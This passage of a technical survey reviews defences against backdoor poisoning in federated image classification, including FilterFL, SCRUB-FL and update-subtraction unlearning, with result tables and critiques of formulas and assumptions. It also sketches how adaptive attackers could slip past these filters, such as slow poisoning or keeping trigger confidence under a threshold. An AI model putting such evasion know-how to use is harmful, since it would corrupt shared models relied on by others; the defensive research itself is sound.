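| Generated data, clustering rule | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

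Plain averaging without an attack reached 88%, so the mean and clustering rules lost almost nothing. The advantage over the older methods is large.

The fixed rule had a true positive rate of 100% on CIFAR-10, but only because it rejected nearly every client. Its true negative rate was 3%. A threshold that suited MNIST was far too strict for this harder dataset, and Zafar and colleagues prefer the other two rules.

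### What happens when nobody attacks

The mean rule also rejects honest clients in rounds without an attacker, for the same arithmetical reason as BayBFed's rule. Zafar and colleagues measured how many in their tests. To vary the clients' data, they divided each class among the clients with a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ sets how uneven the shares are. At $\alpha = 100$ all clients have nearly the same mix of classes, while at $\alpha = 0.1$ most of a client's images typically come from a few classes. The table shows the runs without any malicious client.

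| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Honest updates accepted by the mean rule | Accuracy, mean rule | Accuracy, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 79% | 99% | 99% |
| FMNIST | 100 | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 60% | 88% | 88% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 61% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 57% | 71% | 69% |
| FMNIST | 0.1 | 36% | 10% | 85% |

Discarding 40% of the honest CIFAR-10 updates did no harm at $\alpha = 100$, because the remaining clients had almost the same data as the rejected ones. It did no visible harm at $\alpha = 0.1$ either, where the data was split unevenly. On FMNIST with the same uneven split, however, the filter reduced the model to chance accuracy even without an attack.

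With malicious clients present, the mean rule's accuracy on this version of FMNIST was 10% in 11 of 12 tests. The geometric median's accuracy was between 77% and 85% when a tenth of the clients were malicious.

The clustering rule also failed without an attacker, at 10%, but it reached 83% when 30% of the clients sent the reversed honest average. The attack improved the model because the rule always splits clients into two groups. When some clients are plainly malicious, the rule separates them from the honest ones, and in that test the server accepted 97% of honest updates. Without an attacker, the rule has to split the honest clients, and the server accepted only 26% of their updates.

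Zafar and colleagues conclude that their adaptive rules withstand both attacks and extreme non-IID data. The CIFAR-10 results mostly support this. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 30% malicious clients, the mean rule reached 41% to 67% accuracy, compared with 10% to 33% for plain averaging. The FMNIST results contradict the conclusion, as does one MNIST test with shifted labels, in which the mean rule ended at 11% accuracy and the geometric median at 98%.

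None of the four attacks planted a trigger, which is the most important gap for this subject. In an appendix, Zafar and colleagues name backdoors as the fourth attack but then describe the reversed honest average, and they list backdoors among the things they did not study. Their filter would probably miss most backdoors, because nothing would lead the generator to produce a trigger that the global model has not yet learned.

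### Why the generated labels are not independent

A clean dataset is useful because its labels come from outside the model, such as from a person who looked at a photo and labeled it a frog. The generated samples have labels too, but the only evidence that a sample is a frog is that the global model classifies it as one.

If the generator has trained well, the global model gives nearly every generated sample the requested label, so its accuracy on these samples is close to 100%, whatever its accuracy on real images. A client that returned the global model unchanged would get the same score. The score therefore measures how closely a client's model agrees with the previous global model, and agreement suggests that the client is honest only if that global model is sound.

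This probably explains the collapse on FMNIST. Early in training the global model is poor, so a client that has learned a lot from its own images will often give different answers from it. With non-IID data, the clients also learn different things. The filter then favors the clients that changed the model's answers least, so the next global model is also poor and the same selection repeats. Zafar and colleagues do not test this explanation, but a server could do so by sending one unchanged copy of the global model through the filter in every round and recording its rank.

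A backdoor makes the circularity dangerous. Suppose the global model already contains a trigger for "bird". When the server requests birds, the easiest way for the generator to satisfy the model may be to draw the trigger. Take 100 samples, ten per class, in which all ten "birds" owe their label to the trigger. Two malicious clients preserve the backdoor and match the requested label on 96 samples each. Three honest clients have started to unlearn it, so they miss some of the ten false birds and match on 93, 94 and 95. The mean score is

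$$\frac{96+96+93+94+95}{5} = 94.8 .$$

The honest clients lose points for correcting the model, so the server accepts only one of them along with both malicious clients. This raises the attackers' share of the average from 40% to 67%. FedBayes has the same weakness when its reference model is poisoned, though it compares weights rather than answers.

Less deliberate errors pass into the generated data in the same way. If earlier attacks have trained the global model to classify shirts as coats, the generator will produce "coats" that an accurate model would classify as shirts, and a client whose model classifies them correctly will score worse.

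A defender can instead generate the samples from something other than the global model, as Gai and colleagues do in CLIP-Fed, but attackers can exploit an outside generator too. *Securing Federated Learning Against Novel and Classic* (Bi and Li, 2024) describes an attack in which a large pretrained model produces backdoored synthetic data. When the system uses these data to combine the clients' models, the backdoor spreads to every client, and the attacker does not have to take part in training. A filter that looks for unusual updates finds nothing, because all the updates may be malicious in the same way.

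### FilterFL: drawing only what the model has just learned

A filter against backdoors needs samples that contain the trigger. In tests on network traffic, Tusar and Sazid found that knowledge of the trigger suppressed the backdoor, while scoring the clients' internal representations did not. *FilterFL* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to get that knowledge from the difference between two global models. One generator produces data that reflects what the newest global model learned in the current round, and a second isolates the part that behaves like a trigger. The details and figures below are from the 2023 version, *Protect Federated Learning Against Backdoor Attacks via Data-Free Trigger Generation*.

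The check relies on a model learning a trigger faster than an ordinary class, because the trigger is one simple pattern that always has the same label. Yang and colleagues took a trained digit classifier and gave it one more round of training, either on clean data or on data with a trigger for "2". For each digit, they then generated an image that the new model recognised and the old one did not. Only the poisoned model's image for "2" contained the trigger.

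In a real round, the server first averages all the uploaded models, including any poisoned ones. Call the result $w_{\text{new}}$ and the model it sent out at the start $w_{\text{old}}$. For each class $c$, the first generator makes an image $x_c$ that minimises

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{std}\bigl(f_{\text{old}}(x_c)\bigr) + (1-\gamma)\bigl(1-f_{\text{new}}(x_c)_c\bigr).$$

The first term is the standard deviation of the old model's probabilities. It is zero when the old model gives every class the same probability, and it grows as the probability concentrates on any one class. The second term is small when the new model gives class $c$ a high probability. The loss is therefore lowest for an image that the new model confidently classifies as $c$ and for which the old model gives all classes similar probabilities.

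These images contain more than triggers, because a model also learns a lot about ordinary classes in the early rounds, and may do so for much longer with non-IID data. If the server used the images directly, it would reject clients for teaching the model something legitimate.

The second generator deals with this by making a pattern $t_c$ for each class and testing what the pattern does to the first set of images. The server adds $t_c$ to the images of all other classes and subtracts it from the image of class $c$. The second loss has three terms:

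- The old model should remain unsure about the altered images.
- The new model should assign the images with the added pattern to class $c$.
- The new model should stop assigning the image with the subtracted pattern to class $c$.

Adding the trigger to an image of a truck makes a backdoored classifier label it "bird", but an ordinary feature seldom has this much effect. Adding a bird's wing, for example, does not usually change the label to "bird".

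The server then feeds each pattern to every client's model on its own. If a model assigns $t_c$ to class $c$ with more than 50% confidence, the server excludes that client. For example, it excludes a client whose model gives the "2" pattern a 92% probability of being a 2, but keeps one whose model gives it 22%. The server averages the remaining models to get the actual new global model.

The search for the pattern uses only the old model and an average, both of which are available under secure aggregation. However, secure aggregation makes it impossible to exclude the guilty clients, because the last step needs each client's individual model.

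### How well FilterFL did

Yang and colleagues used 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, and the server picked ten per round. Each malicious client put the trigger on half of its training examples and attacked whenever it was picked. The table shows the backdoor success rate, followed by main-task accuracy, on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 rounds.

| Method | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
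| Plain averaging, no attack | 2.5% / 85.5% | 6.5% / 74.2% |
| Plain averaging | 92.8% / 84.9% | 97.0% / 77.1% |
| Krum | 7.2% / 70.7% | 3.7% / 39.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 78.1% / 84.2% | 97.9% / 68.2% |
| FLAME | 93.8% / 81.9% | 98.9% / 66.9% |
| FilterFL | 2.5% / 85.5% | 7.4% / 72.6% |

FilterFL's figures are close to those of a federation that was not attacked. The 7.4% in the last column is only slightly above the 6.5% for a model with no backdoor. Results on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs were similar, with backdoor success rates below 1%. The filter also worked against attackers who each planted a piece of the trigger, Neurotoxin, and single attacks late in training.

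The defence does not need an honest majority, because it judges each client's model by its response to the pattern rather than by its similarity to other clients' models. On MNIST with 80% of clients malicious, the backdoor success rate was 0.85% and accuracy was 93.8%, about 4.6 points below normal. The other defences compared all failed at that level, with backdoor success rates above 99%.

With so many attackers, about one in 11 draws of ten clients contains no honest client. An implementation needs a rule for rounds in which no client passes, and the obvious rule is to keep the old global model.

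The second generator turned out to be essential when Yang and colleagues removed it in an experiment on traffic signs and used the first set of images as the test patterns.

| Client data | Full filter | Without the second generator |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | 0.1% / 96.4% | 0.1% / 85.5% |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 0.1% / 95.6% | 1.3% / 71.2% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.1% / 95.5% | 41.6% / 94.7% |
| $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.5% / 96.0% | 89.7% / 93.3% |

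In the first two rows, the reduced filter stopped the backdoor but also rejected honest clients, so the model learned less. In the last two, the model's accuracy recovered, but the filter let poisoned models through.

The generators need little training. On CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 0.1$, the backdoor success rate was 87.6% after two rounds of generator training, 3.9% after five and 0.6% after ten. Ten rounds added 3.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds for FLAME and 1.3 seconds for one client's ordinary training. Twenty rounds took nearly twice as long as ten and did not improve the results.

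### The confidence threshold

FilterFL's weakest point may be the 50% threshold. It has to lie above the confidence of honest models and below that of poisoned ones, and the gap can be narrow. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with different thresholds:

| Threshold | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6% / 81.9% | 7.7% / 62.5% |
| 40% | 2.4% / 85.5% | 7.4% / 72.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% / 85.5% | 7.4% / 72.6% |
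| 60% | 15.9% / 84.6% | 45.5% / 75.5% |
| 70% | 62.3% / 85.0% | 91.2% / 76.7% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 60% lets in much of the backdoor. When all clients had the same distribution, the backdoor success rate was only 7.5% even at 70%, so the safe range depends on how much the clients differ, which the server does not know. Yang and colleagues could choose 50% because they could measure the backdoor success rate, but an operator cannot measure it. Accuracy is not a safe substitute, because at $\alpha = 0.1$ it keeps rising as the threshold becomes less safe, and the threshold with the best accuracy also admits the most poison.

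The steep rise above 50% also means that many of the poisoned models were only moderately confident about the generated pattern. Their clients did not try to avoid detection. They trained for six passes, while honest clients trained for two, and put a trigger on every second example. The 2023 tests include no attacker who knew the filter and adapted to it. Such an attacker could use fewer triggered examples, or add a penalty that kept the model's confidence on trigger-like patterns below 50%. This would plant the backdoor more slowly, but the poisoned model might pass the filter.

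They also use a fixed trigger pattern for each dataset. *Color Matters* (2026) criticises most defences in the field for this, including FilterFL. A trigger can keep its meaning while its colour or appearance changes, so a defence that works against one version may not work against another. Natural triggers such as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' racing stripes could be harder still, because FilterFL looks for a pattern that works when the server adds it to any image, whereas racing stripes worked on cars.

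### When the backdoor is no longer new

FilterFL does not treat the old model's answers as correct, so it avoids the exact circularity of Zafar and colleagues' filter. But it still relies on the old model being clean, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the defence has worked in all previous rounds.

The first loss shows what happens if it has not. Assume that $\gamma$ is one half, that there are ten classes, and that any remaining probability is spread evenly among the other nine.

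| Image for "bird" | Old model's probability | New model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bird | 95% | 95% | 0.167 |
| Trigger, old model clean | 10% | 95% | 0.025 |
| Trigger, old model already backdoored | 95% | 95% | 0.167 |

While the old model is clean, the trigger scores far higher than any other image the generator can produce. Once the old model has learned the trigger, the trigger scores no better than an ordinary picture of a bird, and training tends to steer the generator away from it. The server then tests its clients with some other pattern, and the malicious clients pass.

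A single missed attack could therefore leave the filter unable to detect that trigger for as long as the backdoor lasts. The same applies if the server turns on FilterFL halfway through training. Slow poisoning could also evade the filter, because a backdoor that grows a little in each round never makes the old and new models differ much. A server that suspects an earlier attack could use a model saved before the attack as $w_{\text{old}}$, though nobody appears to have tried this. The new model would then also contain many rounds of honest learning, and the second generator would have to separate the trigger from all of it.

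### Clients that build backdoored models on request

*GAN-inspired Defense Against Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning Systems* (Palanisamy Sundar, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes generating backdoored models, whereas the other filters generate images. The server would ask clients to produce these models on purpose, then train a detector to recognise them. GANcrop also trains a detector on labelled poisoned models, but in a simulated federation with public data. In the 2023 proposal, the examples would come from the real clients and reflect their data.

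The clients act as the generator and the detector acts as the discriminator, but unlike in a GAN, they do not compete. In each round the server picks two groups of clients of equal size. The first group trains normally. The server gives each client in the second group a trigger with its own size, shape, colour, position and target class. The client stamps the trigger on a copy of its data, trains on that copy and returns the backdoored model. The server uses this model only as a training example and leaves it out of the average.

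Malicious clients can spoil both groups of examples, so the server checks the examples. A malicious client in the second group might return a clean model, which the server would then label "backdoored". To catch this, the server runs the model on a small validation set, with and without the assigned trigger. On CIFAR-10, it accepts the example only if the average probability of the target class is below 0.3 without the trigger and above 0.4 with it. In one illustration, the trigger raises the probability of "truck" from 0.02 to 0.73, so the server accepts the example.

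In the first group, a malicious client might send a backdoored model that the server would label "benign". The server reduces this risk by squeezing half of the group's updates. For each weight, it finds the range of the clients' values after dropping the two largest and two smallest, then compresses all the values into that range. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the backdoor success rate of individual malicious models from between 80% and 90% to below 35%, which is still a noticeable backdoor in a model labelled "benign".

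The printed formula for squeezing needs a correction:

$$w' = \frac{w - \min}{\max-\min}.$$

If the trimmed range is −0.02 to 0.03, this turns 0.03 into 1 and −0.02 into 0, which would ruin any network. An implementation has to scale the result back to the trimmed range.

The server multiplies each real update by the detector's estimate of the probability that it is benign. An update rated 95% likely to contain a backdoor keeps 5% of its size. An attacker could therefore restore half of the original change by making the update ten times larger, unless this also raised the estimated probability of a backdoor.

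Palanisamy Sundar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10% of them malicious. Each client held data from five of the ten classes. The backdoor success rate fell from 99.4% to 2.1%, and accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. With FLTrust in the same test, the backdoor success rate was 39.3% and accuracy was 72.1%. When the model was trained to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, the backdoor success rate stayed below 8% in every round.

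The detector takes time to become reliable. On CIFAR-10, just over 60% of the models it flagged in round 10 were backdoored, and the share rose above 80% by round 30. On the celebrity photographs, it took about 120 rounds before all the models it flagged were backdoored. The early weakness may matter little, since backdoors planted before the model has converged tend to fade.

The detector also recognised triggers of sizes it had not seen, such as 2×7 pixels when the training triggers had sides of three to six pixels, but these were still small coloured rectangles. If the server asks a malicious client for a backdoored model, the client learns what kind of trigger the detector trains on and could use a different kind in its real attack, perhaps a faint pattern over the whole image.

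The server still needs a validation set with real examples of every class, though only to check the commissioned models. The larger burden falls on the clients, because as many of them train backdoored models as train useful ones, which roughly doubles the work in each round. A hospital might reasonably object to using its computing time for training a backdoored cancer classifier.

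## Repairing a finished model with little or no clean data

SCRUB-FL, by Wehbi and colleagues, also gives the clients extra work, but it uses the results to repair the global model after training. The triggered examples are on the malicious clients' devices, so searching the clients' data might find a trigger that the server could otherwise only guess from the model. Each client looks for suspicious examples and trains a small generator to imitate them. The server combines the generators and uses their samples to erase the backdoor.

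### How a client flags suspicious examples

After its ordinary training in each round, the client examines its data one class at a time. It runs every example with a given label through its model and records the activity of an intermediate layer as a list of numbers, called the example's features. It then applies two tests.

Spectral signatures rely on the pattern that triggered images have in common. The client finds the direction $v_1$ in which the features of the class vary most, since triggered images should lie together at one end of it. With $h_j$ for the features of example $j$ and $\bar h$ for the class average, the score is

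$$s_j = (h_j - \bar h)^\top v_1 .$$

The client flags examples that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The directions $v_1$ and $-v_1$ are equally valid, so triggered images can have negative scores, which the rule as printed would miss. Code should therefore ignore the sign of the score.

Activation clustering splits the features of the class into two clusters and flags the smaller one. If a client has 180 images of real birds and 20 images of cars with the trigger, all labelled "bird", the car images should form the smaller cluster.

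The client keeps every example that either test flags. Honest clients flag examples too, because the clustering always produces two groups, even when all the data are clean.

### From flagged examples to one generator

The client trains a GAN on the flagged examples for 20 passes. SCRUB-FL uses a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator returns an unrestricted score instead of a probability. This makes training more stable on small datasets, provided that the score doesn't change too steeply from one image to the next. A penalty enforces this limit:

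$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G(z))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert - 1)^2\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is a flagged example, $G(z)$ is a generated one, and $\hat x$ lies between the two. The published formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would reward the discriminator for exceeding the limit.

The client sends the generator's weights to the server with its ordinary update and discards the discriminator. The server averages the generators, counting each equally. The server needs only the averages, so SCRUB-FL could in principle work with secure aggregation.

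### The two losses

Once training has ended, the server generates 1,000 samples. It trains the global model to give all $C$ classes the same probability on these samples, while keeping its correct answers on clean labelled images. With $f(x)_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_g}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log f(x_g)_c\Bigr], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\log f(x)_y\bigr],$$

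$$\mathcal{L} = 3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} .$$

Suppose a generated sample contains the trigger for "bird", and the model gives "bird" 91% and each of the nine other classes 1%. The forgetting loss is then 4.15, and it falls to its minimum, $\ln 10$ or 2.30, when every class gets 10%. Wehbi and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by experiment, so that the clean images would not outweigh the forgetting.

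SCRUB-FL's generated samples need no correct labels, unlike ADFL's, but this means the method does not teach the model what a triggered image shows. The repair counts as successful on a stop sign with the attacker's sticker if the model predicts any label other than the attacker's, even a wrong one such as "priority road". Wehbi and colleagues do not report how often the model labelled triggered images correctly.

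### Results against Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse

The tests used 100 clients with moderately non-IID data, and the server picked 20 per round. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were malicious, and each put small pixel patches on 30% of its data. The attacks were of three kinds:

- one trigger with one target label
- several triggers, each with its own target label
- several triggers that work only when all of them are present

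The table averages the results over the three attacks and three shares of malicious clients. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate, followed by main-task accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.39% / 81.67% | 99.08% / 96.18% |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.67% / 72.65% | 9.78% / 42.43% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.70% / 66.98% | 8.62% / 37.26% |
| SCRUB-FL | 4.04% / 77.88% | 3.88% / 91.23% |

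SCRUB-FL lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on traffic signs. With SCRUB-FL, the backdoor success rate on CIFAR-10 stayed between about 3.5% and 5.1% in all nine conditions, while with Neural Cleanse it exceeded 36% in one of them.

Models repaired with the two older methods have suspiciously low accuracy. Wehbi and colleagues blame entanglement, which could explain the result for Fine-Pruning. But they describe Neural Cleanse as a method that retrains the model, and Lian and colleagues measured a loss of only 6.5 points with it on CIFAR-10. A fall from 96% to 37% on traffic signs suggests poorly chosen settings.

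Wehbi and colleagues also don't state how many clean images the older methods received. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) uses a fairer design, giving every repair method the same 1% of clean samples by default.

### The 500 clean images

SCRUB-FL's preservation loss used 500 clean labelled images, five times the roughly 100 that FLTrust needs. Yet Wehbi and colleagues claim that SCRUB-FL needs no large clean dataset on the server, and in one passage they even call for a defence that works "without any clean data at the server". They list reducing the reliance on clean images as future work.

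The 500 images came from the test set, a closer match than an operator could usually obtain. If they were also used to measure the final accuracy, memorising them could have raised it by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, too little to change the comparison.

A more important question is whether the clean images alone repaired the model. A simple control is missing, which is to train on the same 500 images with the same settings but with the weight of the forgetting loss set to zero instead of 3. If the backdoor success rate still fell to about 4%, the clients' flagging and generators would be unnecessary. If it stayed above 90%, the repair would be due to the generated samples.

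The published ablation does not answer this, because it only switches off one flagging test at a time. These are averages over the nine CIFAR-10 conditions:

| Version | Backdoor success rate | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests | 4.0% | 77.9% |
| Without spectral signatures | 5.8% | 70.7% |
| Without activation clustering | 5.3% | 77.0% |

All three versions trained on the 500 clean images and removed nearly the whole backdoor. Worse flagging reduced accuracy more than it strengthened the backdoor.

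Other experiments make either outcome of the control plausible. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) repaired centrally trained models with a small clean set, apparently 500 images for CIFAR-10. Ordinary training of all layers reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch from 100% to 4.87%, close to SCRUB-FL's result, though accuracy fell by seven points. Changing only the last layer left the success rate at 82.34%, even after 2,500 passes.

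Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, found that ordinary training on clean images left most backdoors working, with BadNets the exception. They explain that this training often stops at weights where the model handles both clean and triggered inputs as before. Moving the weights further in the same direction weakened the backdoors with little harm to accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also found that conventional training on clean data sometimes fails, but that a modified version works in most cases.

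SCRUB-FL's tests used pixel patches, the kind of trigger that ordinary training removes most easily. But its repair ran for only ten passes at a low learning rate, and in the test by Lian and colleagues, training on 100 clean images barely weakened the backdoor. Without the control, we can't tell whether ordinary training alone would have produced SCRUB-FL's result.

A second control would keep the forgetting loss but replace the generated samples with noise or with samples from a generator trained on ordinary images. This would test whether the samples have to resemble the trigger.

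### Do the tests flag the triggered images?

The numbers in the experiment are another reason to doubt the generators. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of 100 clients holds 500 on average. A malicious client with 50 images of each class and the target label "bird" would put the trigger on 150 images, or 30% of its data, and label them "bird". Its bird class would then contain 50 real birds and 150 triggered images.

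Activation clustering flags the smaller group, which here consists of the real birds. Spectral signatures do no better. Suppose that all real birds share one position along $v_1$ and all triggered images share another, one unit away. The average lies a quarter of a unit from the triggered images, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.43 .$$

The threshold is $1.5 \times 0.43$, or 0.65. The triggered images score 0.25 in absolute value, so the client does not flag them, but it does flag the real birds, which score 0.75. In this simplified case, spectral signatures can flag triggered images only if they make up less than about 31% of the class, and clustering can do so only if they make up less than half.

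Real features are less tidy, and with non-IID data some clients have many more bird images than others. Attacks with several target labels also divide the triggered images among more classes. The imbalance is worse, however, with 43 kinds of traffic sign. If the signs were equally common, triggered images would make up about 93% of the target class.

The clients may therefore have trained their generators mostly on clean images, even if they followed the procedure. An operator could check this before the repair by running the generated samples through the unrepaired model, which should assign most samples that contain the trigger to the target class. Wehbi and colleagues do not report how many generated samples the model assigned to that class.

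### Clients that do not cooperate

Wehbi and colleagues assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow instructions, including those for flagging examples and training the generator. They argue that the client cannot see which examples the program flags, but the program runs on the client's own device, and the server cannot check what happens there. Model replacement already requires an attacker who changes more than the data.

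The assumption is critical because honest clients have no triggered images. Only the malicious clients' generators can contain the trigger, so the server depends on the attackers for evidence of it. An attacker could train its generator on clean images and send that instead, without weakening the backdoor.

An attacker could also use the repair to damage the model. The server averages the clients' generators without filtering them, so a malicious client could scale up its update, as in model replacement, and make the average generator produce ordinary stop signs. The server would then train the model to be unsure about stop signs, and only the few stop signs in its clean set could counteract this.

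Even cooperative attackers may stop taking part before the last round. The server uses the generator from that round, and only the clients picked for that round contribute to it directly. If the attackers have left by then, what their earlier generators captured may have faded from the average, while a durable backdoor remains in the global model.

### What an averaged generator produces

Averaging the weights of two generators is different from mixing their samples. For example, suppose a tiny generator multiplies the noise $z$ by two weights, $a$ and $b$. One client has $a = b = 1$ and another has $a = b = -1$. Both generators output $z$, but their average has $a = b = 0$ and outputs 0 for every $z$.

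Starting all clients from the same generator makes such a clash less likely, as it does for classifiers in federated averaging. The SCRUB-FL pseudocode sends the current average generator to every client but does not specify that local training starts from it, so an implementation should ensure this.

Even when the generators share a starting point, averaging their weights can make the trigger too faint to be useful. Suppose the generators differ only in a weight that sets the brightness of one corner, and this weight is 0 for fourteen honest clients and 1 for six malicious ones. The average is 0.3, so every image from the averaged generator has a faint patch. Mixing samples from the separate generators would give a bright patch in 30% of the images. The backdoored model may not respond to the faint patch, in which case the forgetting loss has little to erase.

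The patch gets fainter as the number of attackers falls. At least 20% of clients were malicious in every SCRUB-FL test, but Lian and colleagues planted a strong backdoor with four malicious clients out of 100. At that rate, a round of 20 clients would include fewer than one malicious client on average.

Generators trained on one client's data can also be poor to begin with. In his Delft master's thesis, *Improving Defenses against Backdoors in Federated Learning using Data Generation*, Van Moergestel (2025) had ten clients train GANs on their own skewed data. He measured the results with the Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable, varied images. Good generators typically score 8 or more on complex datasets, but his scored about 1 on CIFAR-10, the lowest possible score. SCRUB-FL's clients each hold about a tenth as many images as his did and train their generators on only some of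 them.

### Subtracting a known attacker's updates

If the server knows who the attackers are, it can try to remove their contributions from the model, which is a form of federated unlearning. *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this in two steps that don't involve the clients.

In the first step, the server subtracts everything that the attacker added. With $N$ clients in each of $K$ rounds, equal weights, and $\Delta_{t,i}$ for attacker $i$'s change in round $t$, the new model is

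$$w' = w_K - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\Delta_{t,i} .$$

The server stores only one running sum per client, but it must start doing so for every client from the beginning, because the malicious clients haven't been identified yet. It also needs access to individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation.

Subtraction alone damages the model, because the honest clients trained in response to the attacker's changes. Suppose the attacker's changes to one weight add up to 0.60. Averaged over ten clients, they raise the global weight by 0.06, from 0.50 to 0.56. Honest clients then push it back by 0.02, to 0.54. Subtracting 0.06 gives 0.48, which is too low because the honest clients' correction of 0.02 remains. Over many rounds and millions of weights, such errors ruin the model.

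The second step repairs the damage by distillation, with the damaged model as the student and the backdoored global model as the teacher. Unlike in ADFL, a poisoned teacher does little harm here, because the server uses only clean images, on which the teacher behaves normally. The images need no labels, since the student copies the teacher's probabilities.

Wu and colleagues tested this on IID data with ten clients, one of them malicious. The table includes four alternatives and lists the backdoor success rate followed by main-task accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are for a VGG16 network.

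| Treatment | Must know the attacker | Clean data on the server | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | None | 96.2% / 84.1% | 96.0% / 99.7% |
| Subtraction alone | Yes | None | 0.0% / 32.9% | 0.0% / 11.2% |
| Subtraction, then distillation | Yes | Unlabelled | 2.2% / 84.8% | 0.0% / 99.2% |
| Distillation into a new network | No | Unlabelled | 1.7% / 78.6% | 7.5% / 98.3% |
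| More training by honest clients | Yes | None | 94.3% / 84.2% | 86.5% / 99.7% |
| Retraining from the start without the attacker | Yes | None | 3.8% / 84.3% | 0.0% / 99.6% |

Subtraction followed by distillation did as well as retraining from scratch and took much less time. The zeros for subtraction alone mean little, since a model that recognises only 11% of traffic signs has lost most of its normal ability along with the backdoor.

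Distillation into a new, randomly initialized network deserves more attention than Wu and colleagues give it. It requires no labels, no stored updates and no knowledge of who the attacker is. It lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, and by about ten points with MobileNet, where 14.7% of the backdoor's success also remained.

Both kinds of distillation need plenty of suitable images. Wu and colleagues gave the server the same number of images as one client had, probably more than 4,000 for CIFAR-10, drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. These images were unlabeled, but there were several times as many as the 500 labeled images used by SCRUB-FL. The images need not all be clean. In tests on MNIST, the repaired model stayed free of the backdoor as long as fewer than 10% of the distillation images contained the trigger.

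Missing an attacker can matter more. When four attackers each planted part of a trigger, the complete trigger still worked after the server subtracted one attacker's updates and distilled the model. To disable it, the server had to subtract the updates of at least two attackers.

### Finding out whom to subtract

Wu and colleagues rely on other methods to identify attackers, and *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) likewise begins after a detector has found them. Early detection helps because fewer later rounds then need correction. For this reason, *FedTrident* (2026), a defence for models that classify road conditions, subtracts an attacker's updates when it excludes the client.

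Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Never Too Late* (2022), try to identify attackers after the attack has come to light. They assume that the server has captured one triggered input, for example after a visible failure, and has kept all past global models and client updates:

1. The server runs the captured input through every past global model and compares each output with that of the final model.
2. It marks the rounds in which the similarity changed abruptly, since these probably strengthened the backdoor.
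3. It suspects clients that took part in more than two of the marked rounds.
4. It subtracts the suspects' updates from the final model and rescales the result.

Bayes' rule shows why two appearances are not enough. Suppose that three of 100 clients are malicious, that each has a 50% chance of taking part in an attack round, and that an honest client has a 10% chance. Zeng and colleagues point out that two appearances are then 25 times as probable for an attacker. But honest clients outnumber attackers 97 to 3, so the odds that a client with two appearances is malicious are

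$$25 \times \frac{3}{97} = 0.77,$$

which is a probability of 44%. A third appearance raises it to 79%.

In the MNIST tests with three attackers and a shared trigger, 69% of the suspects were malicious, and the method found 83% of the attackers. Across all settings, its accuracy in identifying attackers was only about 50%. The repair still reduced the backdoor success rate from 97.6% to 5.6% on MNIST and from 99.5% to 8.0% on FMNIST, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 5.3 points, respectively. When the attackers split the trigger among themselves, the backdoor success rate after repair was about 18% on both datasets.

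### Generated images that help a filter

Van Moergestel uses generated data before training and does not repair a finished model. Each client trains a GAN on its own images and generates more examples of the classes it lacks. This makes the clients' datasets more alike, and therefore their honest updates too, so a filter can pick out malicious updates more easily. The server needs no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger or the attackers. Unlike SCRUB-FL, the method can work even if only the honest clients cooperate, because its purpose is to make their updates similar.

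In the hardest tests, one class dominated each client's data and four of the ten clients were malicious. Each cell gives the backdoor success rate, then main-task accuracy.

| Dataset | No filter, generated images | FLAME, original data | FLAME, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.9% / 95.4% | 89.9% / 86.0% | 2.3% / 92.7% |
| FMNIST | 88.8% / 78.0% | 91.3% / 68.5% | 8.4% / 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% / 58.4% | 98.3% / 30.5% | 18.7% / 29.0% |

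The backdoor remained when the generated images were used without a filter, so the images worked by improving FLAME and did little against the backdoor directly. Even poor images were enough to improve FLAME on the two simpler datasets.

On CIFAR-10, neither version of the filtered model was accurate enough to use. A client with almost no pictures of trucks cannot train a GAN to generate realistic ones, and poor generated images can harm the model. With only one malicious client in ten, repairing FLAME's model with generated images reduced the backdoor success rate from 35.2% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 44.6% to 28.8%.

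## Choosing a defence and testing it before use

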